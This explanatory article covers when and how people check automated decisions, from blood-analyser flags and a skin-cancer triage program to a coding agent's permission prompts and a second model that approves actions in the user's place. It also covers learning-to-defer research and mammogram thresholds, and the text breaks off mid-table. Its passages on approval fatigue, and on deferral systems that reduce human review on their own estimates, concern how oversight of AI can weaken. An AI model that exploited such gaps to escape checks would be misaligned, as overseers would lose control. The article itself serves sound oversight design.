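# Human checks on robot and AI decisions: when to examine by hand, how to do it, and whether a machine can take over the check

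## What it means to check a machine's decision by hand

Many automated systems now make decisions that people used to make one at a time, and pass some back to a person. A human check is any step at which a person can stop or change a machine's decision. The person who carries out the check, the examiner, may be a doctor, a laboratory technologist, a driver, a remote operator or the user of a program. Hospitals have used such checks for decades, and software that acts on its own, such as a coding agent, has made them part of ordinary office work too.

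A blood analyser counts the cells in a blood sample and sorts the white cells into types. *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* (Roland, Yakimec and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that connects Vancouver General Hospital's analysers to the laboratory's records. If none of its rules applies to a result, the software releases the result without anyone looking at it. If the analyser's signal suggests blasts (immature white cells, a possible sign of leukaemia) or abnormal lymphocytes, the software holds the white-cell breakdown and orders a smear review, in which a technologist looks at the blood under a microscope.

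DERM, a program from the London company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions that a family doctor has referred as possible cancer. NICE, which assesses treatments and devices for the health service in England, says in *The technologies* that a patient whose lesion is labelled benign leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on when to come back, while a case labelled cancer or pre-cancer goes to a dermatologist. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on two English hospitals that added a second read, in which another reader assesses a case after a first reader, human or machine, has judged it. A consultant dermatologist looked at every case that DERM had marked for discharge and could overturn the discharge.

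The third case is Claude Code, a coding agent from the company Anthropic. It is a language model that reads, writes and runs code on its user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, it can read files without the user's approval but needs approval to change a file or run a shell command, unless the user has already turned off prompts for that command. This used to be the usual arrangement for all users. On 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. A machine in that role is an automated checker. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still lists Manual mode, which prompts the user for approval, as the built-in default for Enterprise plans.

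### Why a decision reaches a person

A flagged decision is one that a machine passes to a person because the machine is uncertain, has found something suspicious, or needs permission to act. The examiner's task depends on which of these reasons applies, so it helps to distinguish the three.

Uncertainty means that the machine has no answer good enough to release. The Vancouver software holds all the results of an adult's sample if the haemoglobin has shifted by 40 grams per litre within 14 days. Such a shift may come from a haemorrhage or from a tube labelled with the wrong patient's name, and the haemoglobin value alone doesn't show which. The software also holds a haemoglobin value outside the range that the analyser measures reliably. The laboratory then follows a fixed procedure, diluting the sample sevenfold and measuring it again. When a machine passes a case to a person instead of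 deciding it, this is called a deferral, and the examiner's job is to find the missing answer.

When a machine flags a suspicious finding, it identifies a possible problem, such as blasts in a blood sample or melanoma in a photograph, so the examiner has a specific claim to test.

When a coding agent requests permission, the examiner has to decide whether anyone wants the action done, which depends on purposes that may not appear in the code. The agent may have computed the right command, but the prompt still appears because a rule requires a person's consent for commands of that type. Some of these rules are close to absolute. According to Anthropic's documentation, no mode of Claude Code automatically approves a deletion aimed at a critical location.

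In practice, a machine can give the same output for different reasons. DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis that crosses its threshold, even when another diagnosis is more likely. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a lesion that is probably a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, but is labelled "melanoma" because it also crosses the melanoma threshold. A dermatologist cannot tell from that label whether the program's scores strongly indicated cancer or only failed to rule it out.

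*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) makes much the same division in its proposed architecture for software built around language-model agents. The architecture provides several routes to a human reviewer. The application's written specification can require review before certain actions, and an agent can request review when it is uncertain. The component that coordinates the agents can also call for review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost across the whole run, which may not be visible in any single action.

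All of these routes leave out all-clears, which are a large class of decisions. In an all-clear, a machine decides that a case is normal or an action is safe and that nothing more need be done, so it raises no flag. The technologist in Vancouver looks for false alarms among the samples that the software held, whereas DERM's second reader checked the cases that the program had cleared for problems it had missed.

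### Where the check sits

A system can require a person to approve every decision of a given type before it takes effect. Manual mode requires this for shell commands, and the second read required it for DERM's discharges. The examiner then has a chance to stop any error in those decisions before it does harm, but every decision has to wait, and sometimes the delay itself does harm. Cancer doctors in Vancouver needed a patient's neutrophil count (neutrophils are the white cells that fight bacteria) before they could start chemotherapy, and a hold on the white-cell breakdown delayed the count. For patients of the cancer clinics, the laboratory's software now releases a preliminary neutrophil count at once and keeps the rest of the result on hold, as Roland and colleagues describe.

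More often the check covers exceptions only. The blood software handles most results this way, letting ordinary samples through and holding the others for people to check. In the agent architecture of Luo and Leon-Garcia, a layer of software between an agent and its tools can allow an action, block it, clean it up (by removing confidential text, for instance) or escalate it to a person. This kind of check depends heavily on the rule that picks the exceptions, because nobody examines an error that the rule doesn't flag.

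The remaining option is an audit, in which a person reviews decisions after they have taken effect. This is too late for a patient the clinic has already sent home or a file the agent has already deleted, unless someone can still call the patient back or restore the file. An audit can still show how often the machine errs and on which cases, including those that no rule flagged. Auditing an AI agent requires a record of what it did, which tools it used, what information it retrieved and who approved each step, because otherwise the auditor can examine only the final result.

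One system can use different positions for different cases and move between them over time. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* allows hospitals to let DERM discharge patients on its own once they are confident in how they run it locally, but recommends continuing a second read for patients with black or brown skin, who make up fewer of the cases so far.

### Approving an output and examining the evidence

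The position of a check determines when a person can intervene. At that point, the examiner may approve the machine's output after reading it and finding nothing odd. Or they may carry out a manual examination, which means looking at the underlying evidence (the slide, the scan, the patient, the command) and reaching their own judgement.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a reviewer examined the evidence or only read someone else's conclusion. Brown, Simonds and Mosse (2026), in *Improving laboratory criteria to reduce unnecessary peripheral blood smear reviews by pathologists*, describe how smears are reviewed at their hospital in Nashville. A technologist examines the smear, writes an interpretation on a form, and sends the form and the slide to a pathologist. The pathologist reviews the slide, the patient's history and the blood counts, then marks agreement or writes a new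 interpretation. A pathologist who read only the form could make the same mark. The mark carries weight because the pathologist also receives the slide and can examine it.

The reason why approval alone adds so little is a matter of elementary probability. Let D be the machine's output and V the examiner's verdict. If the examiner sees nothing except D and knows nothing else about the case, then V can depend only on D (and perhaps on mood or chance), and it follows that

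P(machine is wrong | D, V) = P(machine is wrong | D).

Reading the verdict alone does not change the odds that it is wrong. If 635 reports are all marked "benign", five of them wrongly, a reader who sees only that word cannot pick out the five. Looking at the photographs might help, because the wrong cases may look different from the right ones.

*Clinician-ordered peripheral blood smears have low reimbursement and variable clinical value* examines smear reviews at three institutions. It counts a review as adding clinical value only if the pathologist reported an abnormality in the cells' form that could affect the patient's treatment and that automated tests could not have diagnosed.

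This argument has a limit, because examiners usually know something that the machine does not. A user who reads a delete command may remember that the folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts, and that memory is new information even though the user has opened no file. Commands are also unusual because the output is itself part of the evidence, so reading a command closely starts the examination but does not complete it. Luo and Leon-Garcia point out that an agent's reading of a database may be harmless by itself but may indicate a data leak if a message to an outside party follows. An examiner who sees one command at a time, with no history, cannot make that connection.

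An examination can therefore be more or less thorough, and it is limited by what the examiner can see. DERM's second reader had the patient's clinical information and smartphone photographs, but not the extra pictures taken of some patients with a better camera, which the hospital dermatologists could open. If a photograph hides the feature that matters, it may mislead both the program and the dermatologist. Shared errors are mistakes that two checkers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. They limit what any second look can add, whether by a person or a machine.

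Some checks involve no examination at all. Luo and Leon-Garcia tested their prototype with a script that approved every request so that runs could finish unattended, and their audit trail recorded the approvals as scripted. This was a fair way to test whether the pauses and records worked. A person who clicks "yes" without reading adds no more safety than the script did, but leaves a record that looks like human judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's loss of close attention after many prompts. The broader term is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking, when one's own examination would have shown it to be wrong.

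### Counting the errors

Judging whether a check is worth having requires counting mistakes, and medicine has standard terms for this. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. "Positive" means the machine flags a patient as possibly ill, and "negative" means it gives the all-clear.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine flags the patient | 95 true positives | 270 false positives | 365 |
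| Machine gives the all-clear | 5 false negatives | 630 true negatives | 635 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a sick patient whom the machine clears, and a false positive is a healthy patient whom it flags. The other measures, which Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, define in the same way, are shares of a row or a column:

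- Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the machine flags: 95 / 100 = 95%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears: 630 / 900 = 70%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of all-clears that are correct: 630 / 635 = 99.2%.

For the coding agent, a false negative is a harmful command that the check passes as safe, and a false positive is a harmless command that it blocks.

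Sensitivity and specificity pull against each other. A lower threshold for flagging finds more of the sick and sends more of the healthy for examination, so the choice of threshold is also a choice about the examiners' workload. For a given threshold, Monaghan and colleagues treat both measures as roughly stable properties of a test. Negative predictive value is not stable, because it depends on prevalence, the share of patients who are ill:

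negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) / [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

A high negative predictive value means little unless one also knows how many of the patients were ill. If the invented machine were used in a clinic where 400 patients in 1,000 are ill, and nothing else changed, its negative predictive value would fall from 99.2% to 95.5%. One all-clear in 22 would then be wrong, compared with one in 127 before. Even a useless program can score well where illness is rare. If only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill, a program that labels everybody healthy has a negative predictive value of 99% and a sensitivity of zero.

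A check can find errors only among the cases it covers. An examiner who sees only the 365 flagged patients in the table can send the 270 healthy ones home, but may also wrongly dismiss some of the 95 who are ill. Either decision is an override, which means that the examiner replaces the machine's decision with their own, rightly or wrongly. To find the five ill patients whom the machine cleared, somebody has to look among the 635 all-clears. Suppose a second reader examines all 635 and finds three of the five. The catch rate, which is the share of the machine's errors among the checked cases that the check detects, is then 60%, and finding those three patients took 635 examinations.

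Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on the disease, the examiners' time and what else they could do with it. Anyone who runs such a system first has to decide whether a person should check a given decision. If so, they have to decide what evidence the examiner must see and how much time and skill the check requires. They also have to decide whether a machine can do the check instead without letting through more of the errors that matter.

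## Choosing which decisions a person should examine

A person should examine a decision when the harm that the examination is likely to prevent is greater than what the examination costs. The examiner's time is part of that cost. The rest comes from examiners who overturn decisions that were right. As a formula, the rule is to examine when

p · c · L > k + (1 − p) · w · H

- p is the chance that the machine is wrong about this case.
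- c is the examiner's catch rate for errors of this kind.
- L is the loss that the examiner averts by catching it.
- k is the cost of one examination, including any harm from the delay.
- w is the rate of wrong overrides, the chance that the examiner overturns a decision that was right.
- H is the harm that a wrong override does.

L, k and H have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of work or money. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of error at which an examination pays for itself:

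p* = (k + w · H) / (c · L + w · H)

The table shows this calculation for two requests from a coding agent, using invented figures in minutes of the user's time. One request is to rename a function in a project whose earlier versions are all saved. The other is to delete a data set that has no backup and would take about four working weeks to rebuild.

| | Rename a function | Delete the data set |
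|---|---|---|
| Chance that the machine is wrong (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate (c) | 70% | 70% |
| Loss averted (L) | 5 | 10,000 |
| Cost of examining (k) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Rate of wrong overrides (w) | 2% | 2% |
| Harm of a wrong override (H) | 2 | 30 |
| Expected benefit, p · c · L | 0.07 | 140 |
| Expected cost, k + (1 − p) · w · H | 0.54 | 5.6 |
| Break-even chance of error (p*) | 15% | 0.08% |

The machine is equally reliable in both cases, yet the user should let the rename through and examine the deletion. Even an examiner who caught only one error in 20 would be worth consulting before the deletion. If somebody can undo a mistake, the loss L is only the work of undoing it plus any harm it did in the meantime.

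The last term of the rule is easy to forget, but it can make an examination harmful even when the examination costs nothing. Suppose that a machine is wrong in one all-clear in 1,000, that the examiner catches 70% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct all-clears, and that a wrong override does one-fiftieth of the harm of a missed illness. Over 1,000 all-clears, the examiner prevents 0.7 missed illnesses but makes about 50 wrong overrides, which together do as much harm as one missed illness, so the patients would be better off without the examination.

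### Errors that carry no flag

In practice nobody works through the formula for each decision. People examine whatever the program flags, so the fallback protects only against flagged errors.

Take a machine that makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. Its flags pick out 60% of the errors, and the examiners' catch rate is 70%. Twelve errors then reach an examiner, who catches 8.4 of them on average and overlooks 3.6. The other eight never reach anybody, so 11.6 errors remain. In general, if E is the number of errors and f the share of them that the program flags,

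errors remaining = E · (1 − f · c)

Suppose a set of decisions contains 20 errors, a program flags 12 of them, and examiners catch 70% of those 12. That leaves 11.6 errors, and even a perfect examiner would leave the eight that weren't flagged. Raising the catch rate to 90% would leave 9.2 errors, whereas raising the share of errors flagged from 60% to 90% would leave 7.4. Wider flagging usually brings in more correct decisions too, which examiners may wrongly overturn. If the program flagged 200 decisions to find the 12 errors, and examiners overturned 2% of the 188 correct ones, they would add nearly four new errors to the 11.6.

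Many programs flag a case for human review when their confidence is low, but this misses errors made with high confidence. A program is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 99% of the cases to which it assigns 99% confidence. If it is right in only 95% of them, 10,000 such cases contain 500 errors instead of the expected 100, and a review threshold below 99% misses all 500. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that modern neural networks can be sharply overconfident, and that uncertainty measures that seem reliable on familiar data can fail badly when the data change.

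This kind of overconfidence can be fixed as long as the scores still put the cases in the right order. Whoever runs the program can measure the real error rate at each level of confidence and move the threshold. A wrong order is worse, because raising the threshold can then lower the machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps. Doku proves that this can happen if and only if there is an "inversion zone", a band of confidence in which the machine is right more often than it is above that band. For instance, suppose the machine gets 95 of 100 cases right at a confidence of 80 to 90%, but only 90 of 100 right above 90%. Its accuracy on all 200 is 92.5%. If a manager sends everything below 90% to a person, the examiners receive the cases the machine handles better, and its accuracy on the rest falls to 90%.

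In Doku's experiments, flagging the least certain cases improved accuracy almost steadily in film recommendation, online shopping and hospital triage when the machine was uncertain because it had little data, as with a new customer or a rare category. It often did not when the world had changed since training. On film ratings split by date, Doku used the number of past observations as the measure of confidence, and accuracy fell at three steps, as often as when cases were set aside at random. A long record can make a program confident about tastes that people no longer have. Measures that took account of recency, or of disagreement among several models, reduced the number of falls to one or two.

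### A confidence threshold

The oldest method is the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. As *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises it, each error counts as a loss of 1, and each case the machine declines to decide counts as a fixed loss d. The expected loss from deciding is the chance of being wrong, so the machine should decide only when its confidence is at least 1 − d. If declining counts as a twentieth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 95%.

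This is the rule from the start of the section with a perfect examiner. With c = 1, w = 0, L = 1 and k = d, that rule reduces to "examine when p > d". In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove, slightly more generally, that the reject option is the best policy even if the examiner is fallible, as long as the examiner's expected loss is the same on every case.

For a yes-or-no question, the method needs two thresholds. Madras and colleagues let the program answer "no" when its score is below the lower threshold and "yes" when it is above the upper one, and they send the cases in between to a person. The thresholds need not be symmetrical. If a missed cancer is much worse than a needless appointment, the lower threshold should be close to zero, so that the program gives an all-clear only when its score is very low.

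A threshold is easy to add to an existing program and requires no data about the examiners. It may be good enough for a laboratory or clinic with a few examiners of similar skill, but it fails when the cases that are hard for the machine are even harder for the examiner.

### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send all these cases to the doctor, but patients do better with the uncertain program if the doctor is even worse at recognising them. The program should also hand over more cases of the illnesses the doctor knows well, including some about which it is fairly confident. Madras and colleagues call their method learning to defer, because the program learns from past cases both what to answer and when to use the doctor's answer instead.

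Suppose the machine's decision is wrong with probability p, and an examiner corrects a wrong decision with probability c and overturns a correct one with probability w. After an examination, the chance that the final decision is wrong is p(1 − c) for errors that the examiner overlooks, plus (1 − p)w for errors that the examiner introduces. The examination therefore reduces the chance of error by pc − (1 − p)w. If all errors are equally harmful and examiners' time is not counted, the decision rule is to defer to the examiner whenever the examiner is less likely than the machine to be wrong about the case. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this policy minimises the errors that the machine and examiner make together.

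To train such a program they take an ordinary classifier and give it one more possible output, "defer". Let s(y) be the share of its total score that the program gives to the correct answer y, s(defer) the share it gives to deferring, and m the expert's answer. The quantity that training reduces is

−log s(y) − [m = y] · log s(defer)

where the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. On every training case, the program gains by scoring the correct answer higher. It gains by scoring "defer" higher only on the cases that the expert got right.

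One could instead train a classifier, train a second model to predict the expert's mistakes, and compare the two confidences. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can fall short. A classifier trained alone is fitted to every kind of case. If it is too simple to perform passably on all of them, it would do better to focus on the cases that the expert doesn't handle well, but it can do so only if it learns both tasks together.

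They tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a simulated expert that copied the error rates of real human annotators. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. Together, the program and expert were right 95.1% of the time when comparing confidences and 96.3% with joint training. But the jointly trained program deferred 48% of the images, compared with 21% when comparing confidences. That is about 23 extra examinations for each additional error avoided, which may not be worthwhile, depending on k and L. Their basic loss doesn't account for the examiner's time, though they note that a fixed penalty for each query is easy to add.

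Madras and colleagues ran a similar test on the records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend. They gave their simulated examiner a fact that the program lacked, but reversed 30% of the examiner's answers about younger defendants. The program learned to pass more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones to the examiner, and the best pairs did better than either the program or the examiner alone. However, these examiners were programs with stable habits. Real people and machines working together often do worse than one of them would alone, so a gain in simulation is weak evidence of a gain in a hospital or a court.

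The choice of cases can also create unfairness. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a program sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. Working alone, it wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher than other tweets. For a simulated expert, the gap was 3 points. When a comparison of their confidence decided which of them judged each tweet, the gap for the pair was 44.9 points. A test of equal treatment therefore has to measure the final decisions, after the human check.

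### When examiners' time is limited

The methods so far treat each case separately and assume that an examiner is always free. If a hospital has time for only 50 examinations a day and 80 cases pass the test, it has to rank them. It makes sense to rank them by net benefit, pcL − (1 − p)wH, per minute of examination. Ranking by uncertainty alone would put a rename with a 10% chance of error ahead of a deletion with a 2% chance, even if a wrong deletion would do far more harm.

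The period over which a reviewer's workload is counted also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases for each expert in each batch, such as a working day, because a workload that balances over a month may be impossible on a given day. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) distinguishes such limits on staff from a limit on total spending. Under a spending limit alone, a system could send every case to one cheap and able reviewer, even if that person had no time to review them.

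Flagged cases also form a queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models the moderation of online posts, where each post that the program defers waits until a reviewer is free. The program learns from reviewers' verdicts, so a long queue also delays its learning. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise makes the cost of a deferral depend on the state of the queue. In the decision rule, k rises as the queue lengthens, so the break-even chance of error rises too. A threshold set for a short queue therefore sends people too many minor cases when the queue is long.

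Some research on "budgeted" deferral aims to reduce the number of expert answers a system needs during training. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) matched the accuracy of the standard one with fewer than 40% of the queries to experts. Building such a system takes less expert work, but the method doesn't shorten the queue of decisions for people to examine once the system is in use.

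### Examiners whose accuracy changes

Both c and w vary, even for one person within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an earlier study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If a machine had cleared those cases, the rate of wrong overrides would have risen from about 17% to 28% over the morning.

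Mou and colleagues let the deferral decision depend on the time and on whether the examiner's recent answers were right. They tested this on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each day of a working week. Ordinary learning to defer had an AUROC of 0.792, and their method raised it to 0.837. AUROC is roughly the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen image with a finding above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They took the pattern of fatigue from a real study but exaggerated it so that differences between methods would show, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what would happen in real clinics. Their test on photographs is more persuasive because they replayed three annotators' actual answers in their original order. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although with 200 answers from each person the smallest gain could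 be chance.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models the examiner's accuracy as a function of how many cases they have already handled, with a fixed limit on how many cases go to people. This method doesn't require knowing whether recent answers were correct, which in medicine may take months to find out, but it assumes that people tire along a curve of roughly the expected shape.

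In both approaches, the program decides more cases itself when it estimates that the examiner has become unreliable, so the machine's own estimate reduces human oversight. Mou and colleagues add that a system that rarely defers can't observe that the examiner has recovered, and they suggest deferring a case occasionally to check. They also warn that employers could use the record of an examiner's mistakes to monitor staff.

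The flagging policy can change how well people examine cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common methods for deferring cases to a person. They used chest X-rays, of which about 3% in the training set showed a collapsed lung. When set to defer 10% of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. Sending the dangerous class to people is often desirable, but it means examiners see a mix of cases quite unlike the ordinary one.

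To test the effect of a lopsided mix, the team asked 226 volunteers to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Volunteers classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when the set was evenly mixed, but only 62% when 90% of the set was smooth. An exploratory analysis suggests this was probably because people who had given the same answer many times in a row began to doubt it and switched. The volunteers were not experts and received no feedback, so the result may not carry over to radiologists. Still, it undermines the usual assumption that a catch rate measured on an ordinary mix of cases also holds for the cases a program flags. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling examiners that the mix is lopsided, which is a simple precaution.

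### What a threshold trades away: mammograms

Breast screening provides real numbers for the rule. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms come from women with cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images. A "rule-out" program would clear the lowest-risk images without a radiologist reading them. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) worked out how such a program would have handled 114,229 mammograms taken at one institution between 2006 and 2023. For 864 of them, a laboratory confirmed breast cancer within 12 months. Mirai, an open-source model, scored every mammogram for the risk of cancer within a year, and the team compared the scores with radiologists' original decisions.

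They count missed cancers in three ways. At a threshold of 0.20, the gross count is 223, the number of cancers in the removed images. Radiologists had missed 82 of those anyway, so the net count of cancers lost by skipping the human reading is 141. The adjusted count allows for the chance that radiologists might do better on the remaining images, since they would have fewer to read and a larger share would show cancer. Radiologists had missed 66 cancers in those images. If they now found 30% of these, or about 20, the loss would fall to 121. The 30% is hypothetical, and nobody knows the true figure.

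| Threshold (Mirai score) | Caseload removed | Cancers among removed images (gross) | Of these, found by radiologists (net) | Adjusted loss, assuming 30% | False-positive recalls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | −42 | 593 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | −9 | 2,444 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 45 | 4,109 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 121 | 5,803 |
| 0.30 | 84% | 315 | 205 | 194 | 6,822 |

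In a false-positive recall, radiologists call a woman without cancer back for more tests. At 0.05, the program would have avoided about 27% of these recalls and missed 4% of the cancers that radiologists found. At 0.20, it would have avoided 63% of the recalls and missed 20% of the cancers.

Bernstein and colleagues examine these two thresholds most closely. The score of 0.20, which they call mathematically optimal, maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This formula makes a value judgement by giving equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. With 864 cancers and 113,365 images without cancer, that means accepting one more cancer among the removed images for every 131 more healthy images removed. Few screening programmes would choose that ratio if asked directly.

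They chose 0.05 because, if radiologists improve by 30%, the adjusted loss there is about zero, so rule-out adds no missed cancers overall. This result depends on the assumed improvement. With no improvement, the loss at 0.05 is 30 cancers. With a 10% improvement, the threshold with no overall loss drops to about 0.03, which removes only 21% of the caseload. With a 70% improvement, it rises to 0.09, which removes 53%. Assuming a fixed percentage can overstate the benefit. At 0.02, it implies that radiologists would find 44 extra cancers because their caseload fell by a tenth, which is hard to believe. Bernstein and colleagues accept that the true percentage probably varies with the threshold. They add that radiologists who expect more cancer may recall more healthy women, which would reduce the figures in the last column.

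The decision rule does not need the assumption if one compares bands of scores. For scores below 0.05, human reading found 30 cancers but took 41,127 readings and led to 2,444 false-positive recalls. Reading those images is worthwhile only if finding one cancer outweighs about 1,370 readings and 81 false recalls combined. Between 0.05 and 0.20, there were about 400 readings and 30 false recalls for each cancer found. A clinic could reasonably stop reading the lower band and keep reading the upper one. Averaging over all scores below 0.20 gives about 600 readings and 41 false recalls per cancer, which hides the difference between the bands.

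Bernstein and colleagues stress that these are illustrations from one institution's archive, and they don't recommend either threshold. They counted only cancers diagnosed within a year and didn't separate women by age or breast density. For some of the women, radiologists also had three-dimensional images, which Mirai cannot use. Only prospective studies, such as the screening trials, can show how radiologists behave once a machine has removed the easy images.

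### Setting the threshold and noticing when it is wrong

Whoever sets a threshold should first decide how many needless examinations or wrong overrides are worth accepting to prevent one serious error. A hospital can't read that number off an accuracy curve, and if nobody chooses it, the software's formula will set the tradeoff by default, as Youden's J does. The next step is to measure the machine's error rate at each level of confidence on recent local cases, because the rule needs the real chance of error and a confidence score may be a poor guide to it. Doku advises checking on held-out data, before deployment, that accuracy rises with confidence. The number of flagged cases must then be small enough for the available examiners to handle on a busy day. If it isn't, somebody should openly choose between adding examiners and tolerating more errors.

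Confidence thresholds are unsuitable for some decisions. The break-even chance of error for the deletion in the first table was 0.08%, or about one in 1,250. Relying on the machine's confidence there would require knowing that it errs less often than that on similar deletions, and hardly anyone has enough cases to establish this. It is safer to flag every irreversible action of that type, however confident the machine is.

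Examiners should also audit a small random sample of unflagged decisions to test the threshold directly. If the threshold is right, decisions just on either side of it will be wrong at about the break-even rate, p*. The system is flagging too many decisions if the flagged ones nearest the threshold are wrong far less often than p*, and too few if the unflagged ones nearest it are wrong more often.

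The most visible sign of trouble is too many flags. The threshold may be too cautious, but if the number of flags jumped suddenly, the machine is probably receiving a kind of case that wasn't in its training data, or someone has changed the equipment. Raising the threshold for flags to clear the queue would then be a mistake until somebody has looked at the new cases. It is more worrying, and harder to notice, when examiners find nothing wrong in the flagged cases while errors keep turning up among the unflagged ones, either in the random sample or when patients come back ill. The flags are then on the wrong cases, and moving the threshold will not help much. The system needs a different signal, such as disagreement between two models or a rule about the type of case.

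## Carrying out the examination

Many hospital laboratories have written down every step of examining a flagged blood count, and some have measured how often they find anything by doing so. Most of the steps have an equivalent when a doctor reads an AI's report or a user approves a command.

### From the flag to the report

Suppose a man of 58 tells his doctor he is always tired, and the doctor sends a blood sample to the laboratory in Vancouver. The analyser measures how each white cell scatters laser light. It detects a group of cells that scatter light in a way that almost no cells in healthy blood do, and flags the sample for blasts or abnormal lymphocytes. It also reports a low haemoglobin, 92 grams per litre, and a low count of platelets (the cell fragments that stop bleeding), 84 billion per litre.

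The results then go through the laboratory's release rules, a step called autoverification. Under the rules that Roland and colleagues list, the flag holds back only the breakdown of white cells by type. The haemoglobin and platelet count can go to the doctor straight away, although either would also have led to a smear review in a patient with no earlier results.

Some samples need a repeat run first. For instance, the software orders one if the haemoglobin concentration inside the red cells is below 275 or above 375 grams per litre, because a value that extreme often means something is wrong with the sample. A repeat helps only if it changes whatever caused the error. In some people's blood, the platelets clump in the standard collection tube, and the analyser will count too few of them however often the laboratory reruns that tube. The laboratory needs a fresh sample in a tube with a different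 anticoagulant, and then adds 10% to the count because the extra liquid dilutes the blood.

The man's sample needs no repeat, so a technologist spreads a drop of the blood on a glass slide, stains it and checks it at low magnification for clumps and staining faults. At about 1,000 times magnification, the technologist then sorts 100 white cells by type and finds four blasts. The technologist also notes any misshapen red cells and estimates the platelet count. An average of six platelets per field of view, multiplied by 15, gives 90, close to the analyser's 84.

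If a technologist finds four blasts in 100 cells, the true share could, by chance, be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. If it were 1%, a count of 100 cells would include no blasts more than a third of the time. The laboratory magazine CAP Today points out that the analyser's percentages are more precise because it counts many more cells. The technologist, however, is better at identifying what each cell is. One laboratory's procedure, *ADIF Manual Differential Keyboard*, calls for another technologist, a supervisor or a pathologist to review a doubtful count before it is released.

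A pathologist has to see the slide because it contains blasts. Some laboratories, such as Beaumont Laboratory, have a separate procedure to make sure that the pathologist sees the slide promptly when the blasts are new (*Smears Left for Pathologist Review and Cases Requiring STAT Review*, 2019). In Vancouver, the pathologist's screen shows the patient's recent counts, the analyser's flags and plots, the technologist's reason for the referral and the clinical information on file. The pathologist agrees that the cells are blasts, writes that they suggest acute leukaemia and recommends further tests. The laboratory then releases the white-cell breakdown with that comment and telephones the doctor.

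Few samples reach manual examination. Over two weeks in 2021, the Vancouver software released 88.3% of white-cell breakdowns without human review. Technologists examined slides for 8.9%, and 1.5% went on to a pathologist. In Nashville, Brown and colleagues' figures imply that technologists counted cells by hand after a flag in about 4.6% of samples, and that pathologists reviewed 0.18%.

In Vancouver, a technologist spends about ten minutes preparing and examining a slide, but outpatients of the leukaemia and transplant clinic waited 90 minutes on average for a full report on a flagged count. *Leukoerythroblastosis was associated with 90-day mortality in adult ICU patients with sepsis* describes a hospital elsewhere that runs blood counts around the clock but evaluates flags and reviews smears mainly in the daytime on weekdays. If an analyser there flags a sample on a Saturday night, usually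 nobody examines it.

### The international consensus rules

Laboratories once differed widely in what they chose to examine. In 2002, Beckman Coulter, a company that makes analysers, funded a meeting of 20 experts to agree on shared rules. *The international consensus group for hematology review* (Barnes, McFadden and colleagues, 2005) reports that the experts drew up 83 rules, 15 laboratories tested them on 13,298 samples, and the group then condensed them to 41.

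About a dozen rules in the International Consensus Group for Hematology Review's *Consensus Guidelines* require someone to look at a slide the first time a patient's value crosses a limit. The limits are 100 and 1,000 billion per litre for platelets, and 4 and 30 billion per litre for white cells. A newborn's first sample always gets a slide.

Several rules use a delta check, which compares a patient's new result with the previous one, so that examiners don't have to keep confirming the same leukaemia. If the laboratory has already confirmed blasts in a patient and the white-cell count has since risen by more than the laboratory's limit, somebody must look at a new slide. If the count has not risen that much and only a few days have passed, the laboratory may follow its own procedure.

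During the test, the laboratories examined a smear from every sample, including those the rules would have released, so the group could count what the rules missed.

| | Smear showed a significant finding | Smear showed none |
|---|---|---|
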